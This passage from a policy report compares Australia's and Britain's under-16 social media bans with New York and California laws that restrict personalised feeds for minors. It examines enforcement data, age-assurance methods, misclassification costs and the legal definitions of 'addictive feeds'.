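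- People in Australia can see the material.

The commissioner considers that ten services meet the test: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Messaging, online gaming, professional networking, education and health services are exempt. These include WhatsApp and Roblox, two of the services British children use most. Each company must assess for itself whether the law covers it, and reassess as its product changes.

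Because of the fourth condition, Australia's ban would not apply to a social network without a recommender, endless feed, likes or disappearing posts. The ban therefore also depends on design, at least in principle, though none of the ten services closely resembles such a network.

A court in Australia can fine a company up to 150,000 penalty units, currently A$49.5 million, for serious or repeated breaches, according to *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a comparison of the two countries by the law firm Orrick. Which steps are reasonable depends largely on how well a platform can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

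### Australia's first year

By 30 November 2026, Meta had blocked 1,536,000 Australian accounts whose owners it judged to be under 16. Of these, 1,059,000 were on Instagram and 477,000 on Facebook (GeekRadar, *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia's under-16 rule*, 2026). Meta blocked more than 500,000 of them in the initial rollout, so it blocked about a million later.

The total doesn't reliably show how many children have left. A teenager may have accounts on both services, or open a new one after losing the old one, and Meta will sometimes have misjudged an adult's age. The total also doesn't show how many children the company missed, which can only be found out by asking families.

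eSafety is doing so in a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and their families. Its first results come from 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a covered platform fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026, which means that the number of account holders dropped by about a fifth. The share using a platform at all, with or without an account, hardly moved. eSafety puts it at 85.9% before and 81.5% after.

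By subtraction, the share of children using a platform without their own account rose from about a third of the sample to nearly two-fifths. Presumably some watched logged out and others used somebody else's account. A child who watches logged out can't send messages or follow accounts, and the platform has much less history to personalise with, but the feed may still be endless. For logged-out children, the account ban works rather like a crude feed limit. A child who uses an older brother's account gets a feed personalised for the brother.

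Most children who had accounts before the ban were able to keep them or make new ones, largely because platforms didn't check ages effectively, according to MLex's *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (2026). About half of the children faced no age check, as Biometric Update reported in *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. The spring figures therefore show the effects of a law that companies were barely applying, and provide little evidence of what a well-enforced ban would do.

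An earlier survey was more encouraging. *Is Australian Social Media Age Gating Working* (Howell, 2026) discusses eSafety's first compliance report, which drew on a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Just under half said their child had an account before the ban, and 31.3% said their child had one in late January. The parents' survey included younger children, but that can't explain much of the gap between the two surveys, because their results were roughly the same for the period before the ban and differed by nearly eleven points afterwards. Some children may have got back on by March. Some parents may also not have known about their children's accounts, which would be a reason to trust the children's answers more.

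The government isn't satisfied either. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said in December that there were "still far too many kids on social media". eSafety is investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat are complying, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*. Meta says it has improved its AI detection, made it easier to report underage users and strengthened its blocks on children who try to register again. Opponents have also brought legal challenges, which were due to be heard in November according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

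It is still unknown whether the policy has made children happier. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the study will track wellbeing and mental health, but its first report covers three months and doesn't assess the policy's long-term effect.

At this level of compliance, a benefit would be hard to detect even with good data. Suppose every child who lost an account gained 0.22 standard deviations of wellbeing, the average improvement in trials of cutting down on social media. With about one child in ten affected, the average for all children would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, about the same as the random error in comparing two surveys of 4,000 children. The law also took effect for all under-16s on the same day, so researchers have no similar group of Australian children who were exempt. If the study finds no change in wellbeing, that will be weak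 evidence against bans in general.

### Britain's ban and how a platform can avoid it

The British government consulted the public for twelve weeks from March 2026 and heard from 116,211 people. Among the parents who replied, 90% wanted a minimum age of at least 16 for social media. Only 19% of the children and young people wanted that for every platform, although 66% wanted an age limit on at least some. (People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these aren't estimates for all British parents or children.)

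By the end of April, Parliament had given ministers the power to restrict children's access to online services through regulations, without passing a new Act each time. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 created this power by adding section 214A to the Online Safety Act 2023. Keir Starmer's government announced a ban in June, and Andy Burnham's government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December.

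DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), the announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, describes the test. The ban will apply to a platform if users can view other people's content on it and it also has one of the following:

- an infinite feed
- "persuasive features", such as visible likes, time-limited stories or recommender algorithms, together with a prominent way of interacting with other users

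DCMS expects the test to cover nine of the ten services on Australia's list, all except Kick, plus Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will publish the final list in May. Children will keep access to messaging apps and to services mainly for education, health or listening to music. Ministers say the exercise app Strava will also stay open to them. Strava has a feed and its own version of the like, so a service's purpose evidently still matters.

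Platforms will have to use "highly-effective age checks". Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the rules £18 million or 10% of its worldwide qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with £100 billion of such revenue, the maximum would be £10 billion, far more than Australia's A$49.5 million. Ofcom will get an extra £20 million next year, funded by industry fees.

Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, reports that the ban would not cover a platform that drops the features that trigger it, for example by replacing an infinite feed with a simple one. How much a platform would have to drop depends on what else it offers. The examples below show whether the ban would cover some hypothetical platforms if Ofcom applied the test as DCMS describes it. All of these platforms let users see other people's posts.

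| Design | Would the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Endless personalised feed, with likes, stories and comments | Yes | It meets both parts of the test |
| Endless chronological feed, with no likes, stories or recommender | Yes | The feed is infinite |
| Chronological feed that stops after 20 posts, with likes and comments | Yes | Likes are a persuasive feature, and users can interact |
| Chronological feed that stops after 20 posts, with comments but no likes, stories or recommender | No | It has no infinite feed or persuasive feature |
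| Personalised video feed that stops after 20 clips, with no comments or messages | Apparently not | It has a recommender but no prominent interaction |

The British ban is therefore partly a rule about feed design. A company can keep its under-16s if it gives up certain features, and for a company that wants to keep them, the law works much like a feed limit with a heavier penalty for refusing. But the design rule isn't mainly about personalised ranking. An endless feed triggers the ban even if it uses no data about the child, while a personalised feed may not if it is short and has few social features. An app like Instagram would still be covered if it replaced its infinite feed with a simple one but kept likes and stories as well as comments.

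The emphasis on endless feeds matches children's responses to the government's consultation, in which 81% called infinite scrolling persuasive, compared with 62% for personalised recommendations. These are opinions about what keeps people on an app, not measurements, and children may notice a feed that never stops more easily than one that a model has ordered well. Still, these responses are a reason to doubt that a law aimed only at ranking would deal with compulsive use.

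It is hard to predict how many companies will use the exit. Rebuilding a whole app around the needs of its under-16s would be expensive if adults then spent less time on it. A separate version for children seems more likely, and DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) suggests this too when it says platforms have an opportunity to create spaces designed for children. Some platforms might find the exit worth taking if Ofcom judges such a version separately from the main app. Otherwise, the ban will work for most of them much as Australia's does.

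To close the gap that the Australian survey exposed, the British government also intends to lay further regulations by May 2027 that would stop companies from offering infinite feeds and similar features to people without accounts. Otherwise, many children under 16 could keep scrolling on a platform after losing their accounts.

### British rules for 16- and 17-year-olds

A ban that ends on a sixteenth birthday gives the teenager every feature at once, and charities, companies and families warned ministers about this "cliff-edge". DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's July response, proposed protective settings for 16- and 17-year-olds. Platforms would switch off autoplay and personalised feeds, and would block access and mute notifications between midnight and 6am. The teenagers could reverse any of these settings themselves.

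In December, DCMS confirmed the overnight curfew and the autoplay default but did not mention personalised feeds, so it is unclear whether ministers still plan to switch them off. If they do, Britain will have a ban for younger children and a mild feed limit for older ones, with a non-profiled feed as the default that any 16-year-old can turn off.

Defaults can have a strong effect even when they are easy to change. Ofcom tested several protective settings, on by default, on a mock social media platform with adults and with children aged 13 to 17, and 95% of participants left them on. DSIT accepts that people may behave differently on a real platform, where a teenager has friends to keep up with and a feed that used to be more entertaining. Still, the experiment suggests that a default would affect many teenagers who would never look for the settings themselves.

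### Bans elsewhere

By early December 2026, dozens of countries and the European Union had introduced bans for minors or begun work on them, according to Smalley. *UK Social Media Under-16s Ban*, a summary by the marketing agency Performics, reports that Indonesia began enforcing restrictions similar to Australia's in 2026 and that Malaysia launched a ban with age verification in June. France, Denmark, Greece, Poland and Canada were considering similar measures in June, according to the same summary. The European Commission has proposed what it calls a "social media delay", according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. California considered a ban but changed its bill into a feed limit.

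### The case for excluding children

Supporters of bans argue that no family can solve the problem alone. A parent who keeps a 13-year-old off Instagram may protect her from its feed, but she misses the plans and jokes that her classmates share there. The American students were in the same position, as they would have paid to be rid of TikTok if their fellow students left too. Haidt and Rausch make this argument, as does the British government. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary who announced the ban, said that a clear line would help parents and "set a new normal for future generations". DSIT compares that norm with the accepted view that alcohol isn't suitable for children.

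This is a good argument for a rule that nearly everyone follows, but Australia doesn't have one yet. eSafety's figures suggest that about 26 children in a class of 30 would have been using a covered platform before the ban, and 24 or 25 after it. A child who obeyed the law would have been almost as isolated as one whose parents had acted alone. Supporters can fairly reply that new norms take time, and that a better test is today's eight-year-olds, who may reach secondary school without ever having had an account. Australia's results so far neither confirm that nor rule it out.

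A minimum age is also simple. Parents can explain it in one sentence, and a regulator enforcing it doesn't have to judge whether a ranking formula with changing weights is good for a 14-year-old. Kendall complained that companies had had "countless opportunities" to make their products safe and had not taken them. Deciding which services the ban covers is a little less simple, because someone has to determine what makes a feed infinite or a way of interacting prominent, and why the ban should cover Pinterest but not Roblox.

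The most important argument in choosing between a ban and a feed limit concerns harms that ranking doesn't cause, above all those from adults who contact children. The National Crime Agency and police chiefs told DSIT that the internet is now one of the main places where some forms of child sexual abuse happen. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, gave platforms "where adults are able to exploit or groom" children as her first reason for the British ban. A feed limit is the wrong policy for a government that most wants to prevent those harms.

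But British ministers also intend to restrict livestreaming and contact between children and strangers on every service that offers them, including games, unless a company can satisfy the government that it manages the risk safely. If those rules work, they will protect children on services outside the ban, and they could have protected children on Instagram without one. The case for adding a ban then depends more on peer pressure, compulsive use and distrust of the companies.

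DSIT acknowledges that researchers don't know whether heavy use causes poor mental health. Its panel of academic experts took the preliminary view that harms are small when averaged over the population, more serious for some high-risk young people, and accompanied by real benefits. Ministers still chose to act on anything that looks capable of causing real harm. Most teachers appear to agree, since 90% of National Education Union members in a poll supported a minimum age of 16, and the House of Commons Education Committee called for a statutory ban in May, as SCL's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* records. Whether that caution is sensible depends on how much children lose by being excluded, and parents and children differ sharply on this. In the consultation, 40% of children thought that the benefits of social media outweighed the risks, but only 11% of parents did.

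### The case against

Some of those benefits are hard to replace. Larry Magid, who runs the American online safety charity ConnectSafely, argues in *Regulate Social Media, but Don't Ban Teens* that social media is unlike alcohol because it is "fundamentally about speech". Young people use it to follow the news, argue and publish their own work. He worries especially about gay and transgender teenagers looking for support they can't get at home, and about those whose families are abusing them. Magid advises Meta on safety, and his charity has taken money from Meta, Snap and TikTok, so he isn't neutral. But children told the British government similar things. One wrote that social media helps LGBTQ+ children who can't come out to anyone offline feel safe.

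DSIT replies that children will still be able to learn, read the news, talk to friends and find help online. For most children that may be a reasonable substitute. It is less convincing for the teenagers Magid has in mind, because they need to find people they don't already know, and messaging apps connect them with existing contacts. Britain's restrictions on contact with strangers could make that even harder. The loss would affect a minority, so like the worst harms of social media, it might not show up in average wellbeing.

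Several child-safety charities that had campaigned for tougher rules had doubts about a ban. Just before the June announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *UK under-16 social media ban* that they feared a blanket ban could backfire and thought it was the wrong fix. Demarco (2026) of Save the Children warned in *Beyond a ban* that urgency can narrow people's thinking about children and technology. According to DSIT, many charities wanted a package of stronger rules for platforms, better age checks and more education. Their disagreement with ministers is mostly about the remedy; the children's charity NSPCC, for example, has called for tougher action against the platforms.

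Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson for culture and media, voiced a common fear when she predicted that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms that the British ban doesn't cover. She called the ban "riddled with loopholes". DSIT answers that the Online Safety Act already protects children on thousands of services, including small ones. By June, Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations under the Act and issued over £4 million in fines. This is a start, but £4 million isn't much of a deterrent to an industry this size, and a small service based abroad may not pay at all.

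Australia's experience doesn't yet show how serious a problem migration to smaller services would be. Four in five children there still use the main platforms, so they have little reason to look for an obscure alternative. Even if few have moved, that would be weak evidence that a stricter ban wouldn't cause migration. The better Britain's age checks work, the more children will look for alternatives, and the more the result will depend on how Ofcom polices the smaller services.

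The objection most relevant to personalised feeds is that a ban removes companies' need to build anything better for children. If 14-year-olds are banned from Instagram, Meta has no legal reason to make it good for them. Magid would rather companies ended infinite scroll for teenagers, sharply limited notifications and adjusted recommendations so that they stop pushing children towards ever narrower or more extreme material. Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, welcomed the British ban but said that naming platforms isn't enough without tackling addictive design.

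Britain's exit is a partial answer because it is close to what Magid says he would support, a law that let teenagers stay once a platform had removed or significantly curtailed its addictive features. The threat of losing every user under 16 may even push companies harder than a feed limit would. But companies that don't value those users enough to change can leave the product as it is and try to keep children out. Some children will get in anyway. A 13-year-old who passes as an adult gets whatever feed and contact settings the platform gives adults, and the company has no reason to think the user is a child.

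## Age checks, which both account bans and feed limits need

A platform can't withhold personalised ranking from 15-year-olds unless it knows which of its users are 15, so it has to sort all its users by age, adults included. Britain and Australia need the same sorting for their account bans. A feed limit therefore isn't much better for privacy than an account ban, even though nobody has to leave the platform. The two remedies differ mostly in what happens to people whose age the platform gets wrong.

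### How platforms find out a user's age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The simplest method is to ask users their age, which doesn't work well because children can lie. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains proposed rules for the state's 2024 law on addictive feeds (SB 976), cites studies showing that millions of children under 13 use services whose terms exclude them. All the other methods reveal some information about the user to someone else.

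| Method | What the user does | What it reveals, and to whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie | Name, exact birth date and perhaps home address, to the platform or its contractor | Some adults have no document or won't share it |
| Face estimate | Takes a selfie or a short video | An image of the face, to whoever runs the software | Poor at separating people close to the age limit |
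| Inference from behaviour | Nothing | Nothing new, but the platform draws a conclusion from its record of the user | A new account has little history |
| Device or app-store signal | Enters an age when setting up the device, or has a parent do it | An age band, to the apps that request it | Someone can enter a false age |
| Cryptographic proof | Gets a digital credential from a body that has already checked their age | Only that the user is old enough, to the platform | Somebody still has to do the original check |

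Face-based age estimates come from a model trained on pictures of people whose ages are known. A model that is typically wrong by two years would hardly ever mistake a 40-year-old for a child, but it would struggle to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is the distinction these laws require. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the ages of the people tested. The California department also warns that error rates can differ between demographic groups, and that children may try to fool the software with a photograph or recorded video.

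Inferring age from behaviour requires the least from users, and Meta already uses AI detection to look for underage Australians. But the method depends on a detailed record of what each child watches and likes, so a platform that stopped profiling children altogether could no longer use it. Feed limits restrict how platforms use these records for ranking, while relying on inference gives platforms a reason to keep them.

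Storing documents and images of faces also creates a security risk. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, cites a data breach at the chat service Discord as an example of the danger of individual sites running their own checks. California's answer is to have the device supply the user's age.

### California's device signal

AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text of a later amendment, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), shows how the system will work:

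1. When someone sets up a new phone or computer, the operating system must ask an adult or a child's parent for the age or birth date of its main user.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and first opens an app, the app's developer must request the band, either from the operating system or from the app store.
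4. The developer must treat the band as the main evidence of the user's age, unless it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the band is wrong.

The law doesn't require anyone to show an identity document or their face. Buffy Wicks, the assemblymember who wrote it, called it a "scalable, privacy-first approach" (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support*, 2025). The operating system may send only the information the law requires, and neither it nor the developer may share the signal for other purposes.

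The signal still reduces privacy, because developers must request it even for apps that aren't social media. The developer of a torch app or a puzzle game will learn that a particular phone belongs to someone aged 13 to 15. Although this reveals much less than a passport would, the information goes to many more companies.

The bigger weakness is that the signal depends on an age somebody typed in. California's Department of Justice won't let a platform rely on a user's own statement that she is an adult, but it accepts an adult signal from her device, which may be based on a false statement she made to Apple or Google. The system works best when a parent sets up the phone. A 14-year-old who sets up a second-hand phone alone can claim to be 30, and every app will then receive the wrong age band.

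### Whether AB 1709 forces stricter checks

California's AB 1709 forbids personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from January. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has opposed it throughout. In April, when the bill was still an account ban, Buckley (2026) wrote for EFF that it would force every user to verify their identity. After lawmakers turned it into a feed limit, Alajaji (2026), also for EFF, argued that it still threatened every Californian's privacy. By the time it passed, EFF (2026) was making a weaker claim than Buckley's, that the law would "push platforms" towards government IDs or face scans.

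The enacted version of AB 1709 requires platforms to take "reasonable measures" to keep under-16s from getting the forbidden features, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026), which summarises Meta's legal complaint, describes a condition that platforms must meet before giving the features to users of any age, not only those who look young.

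Supporters of the bill have answered the privacy objection mainly through its design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the amended bill has a platform rely on the AB 1043 signal if there is one, and otherwise requires it to follow the age assurance rules made under SB 976. The committee says this avoids "duplicative" age checks. An adult whose new phone signals that she is over 18 can get a personalised feed without showing anyone her face or passport, so Buckley's claim isn't true of the law as passed.

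EFF's later claim is harder to dismiss, because many people will have no signal. Devices set up before 2027 don't have to offer the age question until July, six months after AB 1709 takes effect, and even then the operating system only has to let the owner answer. Operating systems under open-source licences, such as most versions of Linux, are exempt. Lawmakers also dropped a plan to extend the signal to browsers and websites, so people who use Instagram only through a browser may not have one. EFF welcomed the exemption and the narrower scope, and withdrew its opposition to the amending bill as a result (EFF, 2026). Yet these concessions probably increase the number of adults who will need a stricter check to get a personalised feed.

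Under the proposed SB 976 rules, a platform may check age using behavioural or biological signals, verified information other than age, or cryptographic techniques, according to a summary in Mondaq (2026). It may not rely on self-declaration or make an identity document the only option. Someone who opened a Facebook account in 2009 might pass on that history alone, while a 19-year-old with a new account and an old laptop is much more likely to need a camera-based check.

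Whether companies will demand more than the law requires depends partly on which mistakes cost them money. EFF accepts that AB 1043 doesn't require age verification, but argues that penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child will push operating system providers and app stores towards it. The Act protects companies that comply in good faith from liability for a wrong age signal, which weakens that argument. Social media platforms could face more pressure, because AB 1709, as the bill stood in June, included penalties of up to $50,000 per child for a knowing violation, while companies face no comparable penalty for mistaking an adult for a child.

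EFF also complains that the three laws conflict. They at least use different age limits. SB 976 protects everyone under 18, and its rules test for that age, whereas AB 1709 protects under-16s. The device signal can serve both laws because it has a band for 16- and 17-year-olds, but a face-estimation tool tuned to recognise adults may not be good at recognising 16-year-olds.

The rules aren't final. In late November the California Department of Justice was still reviewing comments on them, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has 30 working days to review them, so platforms may have to start checking ages in January while the rules are still in draft.

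### The civil-liberties objection

EFF objects to all forms of age verification. It argues that people who have to link their offline identity to their accounts lose their anonymity, and that the stored data will attract hackers. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar whom the Senate committee quotes, argues that adults who can't or won't link a government ID to their online activity will lose access to lawful speech. Someone who posts under a false name about an abusive partner, for example, might not upload a driving licence for fear of being identified.

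This objection is strong against document checks, fairly strong against face scans, and much weaker against an age band that a user types into her own phone. EFF, however, says that every method of verification demands sensitive information tied to identity. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), another privacy advocate, is less critical and applauded the proposed SB 976 rules as protective of both privacy and speech.

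Under those rules, a platform could collect only the data the check needs, could use it for nothing else, and would have to delete it immediately afterwards. That should make a breach less damaging if companies comply, but it can't reassure someone who doesn't trust the company to delete the data. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that age assurance would cost operators with the most users an average of $82,707 in the first year. It finds no cost to consumers, though it evidently doesn't count any loss of privacy.

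The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology industry group, wants the law to apply only where a company actually knows that a user is a minor, because it doubts that age verification is constitutional. That would spare most adults an age check, but it would also reward companies for not finding out how old their users are.

American courts haven't settled whether requiring age checks for social media is constitutional. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites, reasoning that nobody has a right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age. Most social media posts aren't obscene, so that reasoning may not apply to them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to rule on SB 976's age checks until it knew what they would involve.

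### What mistakes cost under each remedy

Suppose a platform has one million accounts, 8% of them held by children under 16. It checks every account and wrongly classifies 5% of the children and 5% of the older users. These figures are invented, and real errors would cluster among users close to the age limit.

| | Under 16 | 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 80,000 | 920,000 |
| Classified correctly | 76,000 | 874,000 |
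| Classified wrongly | 4,000 | 46,000 |

The platform misclassifies 50,000 people, 92% of whom are old enough to use the service. Of the 122,000 accounts it labels as children's, 38% belong to older teenagers and adults. This happens even though the check is equally accurate for both groups, because far more users are over 16.

Under an account ban, each of those 46,000 people loses an account and its contacts, photographs and audience, unless they can prove their age. Under a feed limit, they lose only the personalised ranking. This might be a nuisance for someone who mainly follows friends, and it could remove most of the reason for opening TikTok for someone who uses it to discover new videos, but neither is as bad as being locked out.

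A feed limit also helps privacy indirectly, because people who lose only their personalised ranking have less reason to send sensitive evidence to get it back than people who lose their accounts. The first age check is the same under either law, but California's proposed rules would let anyone misclassified appeal with further evidence, and the obvious evidence to send is an identity document. If half of the 46,000 sent one to recover their accounts, the platform would receive 23,000 documents, compared with 4,600 if a tenth sent one to recover their ranking.

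An adult mistaken for a child could still lose their account under a feed limit. Bot Mutiny reports that AB 1709 requires a platform to delete an under-16's account unless the child can keep one without the forbidden features, and a company may decide that such a version isn't worth building.

The two error rates are also unlikely to be equal in practice, because a company that fears penalties for missing children can make its check stricter. If it then missed only 1% of the children but wrongly flagged 15% of everyone else, 800 children would get through and 138,000 older users would be restricted by mistake. The proposed SB 976 rules would have a similar effect, because they require a platform to treat a user as a possible minor when the check is inconclusive. This is much easier to justify when the user gets a duller feed than when they lose their account.

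Companies' reports will be of limited help in filling in this table for a real platform. The proposed rules would make each operator publish a figure for how well its method identifies minors, but not how many adults it mistakes for minors. They also ask for methods that are "reasonably effective" without setting a minimum accuracy. In Australia, about half of the children faced no check at all, which an error rate for the technology would not show.

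### Applying the same feed rule to everyone

A government could avoid age checks by forbidding personalised feeds for all users. Platforms could then comply without knowing anyone's age, and the rule would also cover the 4,000 children the check missed. An account ban can't avoid age checks this way, because barring everyone from having an account would abolish the service.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 requires companies either to estimate which users are children, with a level of certainty appropriate to the risk, or to give all users children's privacy protections. Courts have blocked parts of the Act and the litigation continues, but the same principle could apply to feeds. A company that didn't want to check ages could stop personalising feeds for everyone.

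Adults who like their ranking would lose out. In the example, 920,000 people aged 16 or over would lose it, twenty times as many as would lose it by mistake under a feed limit for children. The experiments on adults suggest many wouldn't suffer much. Twitter users scarcely preferred the posts its ranking chose for them, and people who switched off X's algorithm were about as happy as before. But those services work reasonably well with a feed of followed accounts. TikTok depends far more on recommendations, and so do people with unusual interests or no established audience. EFF points out that users rely on ranking to find readers for their own posts as well as things to read.

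A milder rule would start everyone on a non-profiled feed and let anyone turn on personalised ranking. Adults could do so in a few seconds, and Ofcom's experiment with protective defaults suggests that many children would leave the setting alone. But a 13-year-old who wanted personalised ranking could also turn it on, and the platform couldn't stop her without checking her age.

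## Forbidding personalised feeds for minors

Laws in New York and California do not let minors choose a personalised feed for themselves. They forbid platforms to give minors one, in some cases unless a parent agrees. New York passed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024. California passed SB 976 the same year and AB 1709 in 2026. All three laws will apply in full by the end of January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

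### What the three laws forbid

The laws define "addictive feed" in much the same way. Under the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), a feed is addictive if it shows a user several pieces of media that other people have posted or shared, and if software recommends, selects or prioritises them "based, in whole or in part" on information associated with that user or the user's device. California's definition also covers feeds based on information the user has provided. According to the California Assembly's floor analysis, AB 1709 copied its definition almost word for word from SB 976.

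Because of the words "in part", a platform can't comply by giving a child's viewing history only a small weight in the score. A feed doesn't have to be addictive to meet the definition of "addictive". The definition covers a personalised feed that nobody finds engaging, but not a feed designed to keep the average person scrolling for hours if it uses no information about the individual user.

Each law then lists exceptions. With some differences in wording, a platform may still use or show a minor:

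- information that it doesn't keep linked to the user or device, provided it doesn't concern the user's past interactions with other people's posts
- searches
- privacy and accessibility settings, and technical details of the device
- the user's express request for a particular post or author, or to block an author or move one up or down
- private messages
- the next item in an existing series from the same source
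- whatever it needs to use to comply with the law

The laws differ more in whom they protect and what else they restrict.

| | SAFE for Kids Act (New York) | SB 976 (California) | AB 1709 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age line | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Can a parent consent to an addictive feed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Services covered | Platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds | Sites and apps with an addictive feed as a significant part of the service | Social media platforms with an addictive feed or autoplay as a significant part of the service |
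| Other limits | Notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6am need parental consent | Notifications between midnight and 6am, or in school hours, need parental consent | No autoplay; the attorney general can add other features |
| Start | 25 January 2027 | Already covers users the platform knows are minors; from 1 January 2027, covers anyone it hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult | January 2027 |

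From January, a 15-year-old in California can't have a personalised feed on a covered platform, a 17-year-old can have one if a parent agrees, and an adult can have one after passing an age check.

New York's Act limits only notifications "concerning an addictive feed", so a platform could presumably still notify a teenager overnight about a message from a friend. California's SB 976 restricts notifications from covered services more generally.

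New York's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation and ask a court to make a company give up profits or destroy data it gained unlawfully. The attorney general cannot sue until late July 2027, 180 days after the Act takes effect. AB 1709, in the version the California Senate Judiciary Committee published in June, allows up to $50,000 per affected child for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one, and lets local prosecutors bring cases as well as the attorney general. A platform that negligently gave 1,000 children a forbidden feed would risk up to $25 million in California, and up to $5 million in New York if a court counted each child as one violation.

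### New York's rules

The SAFE for Kids Act couldn't take effect until the attorney general had written rules for it, which took two years. The final rules came out on 28 July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a platform is covered if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. If the users of a chat app spend an hour a day on it, including ten minutes on a tab of recommended videos, the share is about 17%, so the app isn't covered and can go on personalising the videos for a 12-year-old. At twelve minutes, it would be covered. Because the test uses the time of all users, an app could still not be covered even if its youngest users spent half their time in the video tab.

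The rules also cover what a user has done on other platforms, so a company can't replace a child's viewing history with a profile obtained elsewhere.

New York sets accuracy limits for age checks, which California's proposed rules do not. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a method may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, and no more than 15% of 17-year-olds. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. The looser limit for 17-year-olds is sensible, since a personalised feed is less of a worry for them than for 12-year-olds, and a stricter limit would make platforms turn away more young adults by mistake.

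EPIC (2025) had urged New York to go further and have platforms turn addictive feeds off by default for everyone, then check the ages only of people who asked for them. The Act comes close, because a platform can't give anyone an addictive feed until it has determined that the person is an adult or obtained a parent's consent. A company that wants to collect as little data as possible can wait to check someone's age until they ask for such a feed. Most companies will probably prefer to check early, since their adult users expect the usual feed as soon as they open the app.

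### Hard cases

TikTok's main feed clearly meets these laws' definition of an addictive feed, but other feeds are harder to classify. The table gives the most natural reading of the statutes, though regulators or courts may read them differently.

| Feed | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Allowed | Allowed, unless audio or video plays automatically |
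| Search results | Allowed, if they respond only to that search | Allowed, if the platform doesn't keep the search terms linked to the user |
| Posts on topics the child picked and the platform saved | Doubtful, unless each topic is a group or page the child joined | Probably forbidden |
| The most-liked posts on the platform | Allowed | Allowed, though AB 1709 forbids autoplay |
| A feed from a ranking provider the child chose | Depends on the data the provider uses | Depends on the data the provider uses |

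The first row includes a condition that could affect video apps. A list of the accounts a child follows is information about the child, so a feed built from it is lawful only because of the exception for accounts the user has asked to see. In California, but not in New York, that exception excludes audio or video that plays automatically. A strictly chronological feed of followed accounts could therefore be an addictive feed in California if each clip starts by itself. It could matter a great deal to TikTok whether a clip that starts when the child swipes to it counts as playing "automatically".

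Chosen topics are the hardest case. Suppose a 14-year-old tells an app that she wants posts about astronomy. She has asked explicitly, and the app has inferred nothing from her behaviour, but both states limit the exception for express requests to particular posts and sources. New York's exception includes groups and pages, so it would clearly allow her to get posts from an astronomy group she joined. California's mentions only specific media and the people who made or posted it. If the app saves her interest in astronomy and uses it to select posts by people she doesn't follow, it is using information linked to her, and no exception clearly applies. The app would be much more likely to comply if she opened an astronomy page herself each time and it kept no record of that.

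The same gap affects what children can avoid. A platform that can't learn from what a child skips has to rely on her explicit requests. The laws let it act on a request to block an account, but it's unclear whether they let it act on a request to see nothing about dieting. New York's Act expressly protects moderation in good faith, so the platform can still remove dieting videos for all minors, but a child who finds them harmful has to rely on the company to do so.

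Lawmakers could fix the gap by adding topics to the list of express requests. A company might then offer thousands of very narrow topics and keep prompting children to tick them, which could give it much the same profile that the law was meant to stop it using. Limiting the list to a few broad topics and banning prompts would avoid most of this.

By contrast, the laws clearly allow popularity lists, which may not be good for children. In *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules* (2026), New York promises that under-18s without parental consent will see only posts from accounts they follow or otherwise select, in a set order such as newest first. The Act doesn't require this, because it restricts feeds that use information about the user, and a list of the most-liked posts uses none. Maya's app could therefore lawfully show her the popularity feed, in which the diet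 video came second.

A platform could go further and rank posts by how likely the average user is to watch, like or share them. This would still be engagement-based ranking, but without a personal profile. The June text of AB 1709 bars platforms from using data from age checks for recommendations, so a company couldn't use the age signal from a 14-year-old's phone to show her whatever keeps others her age watching longest.

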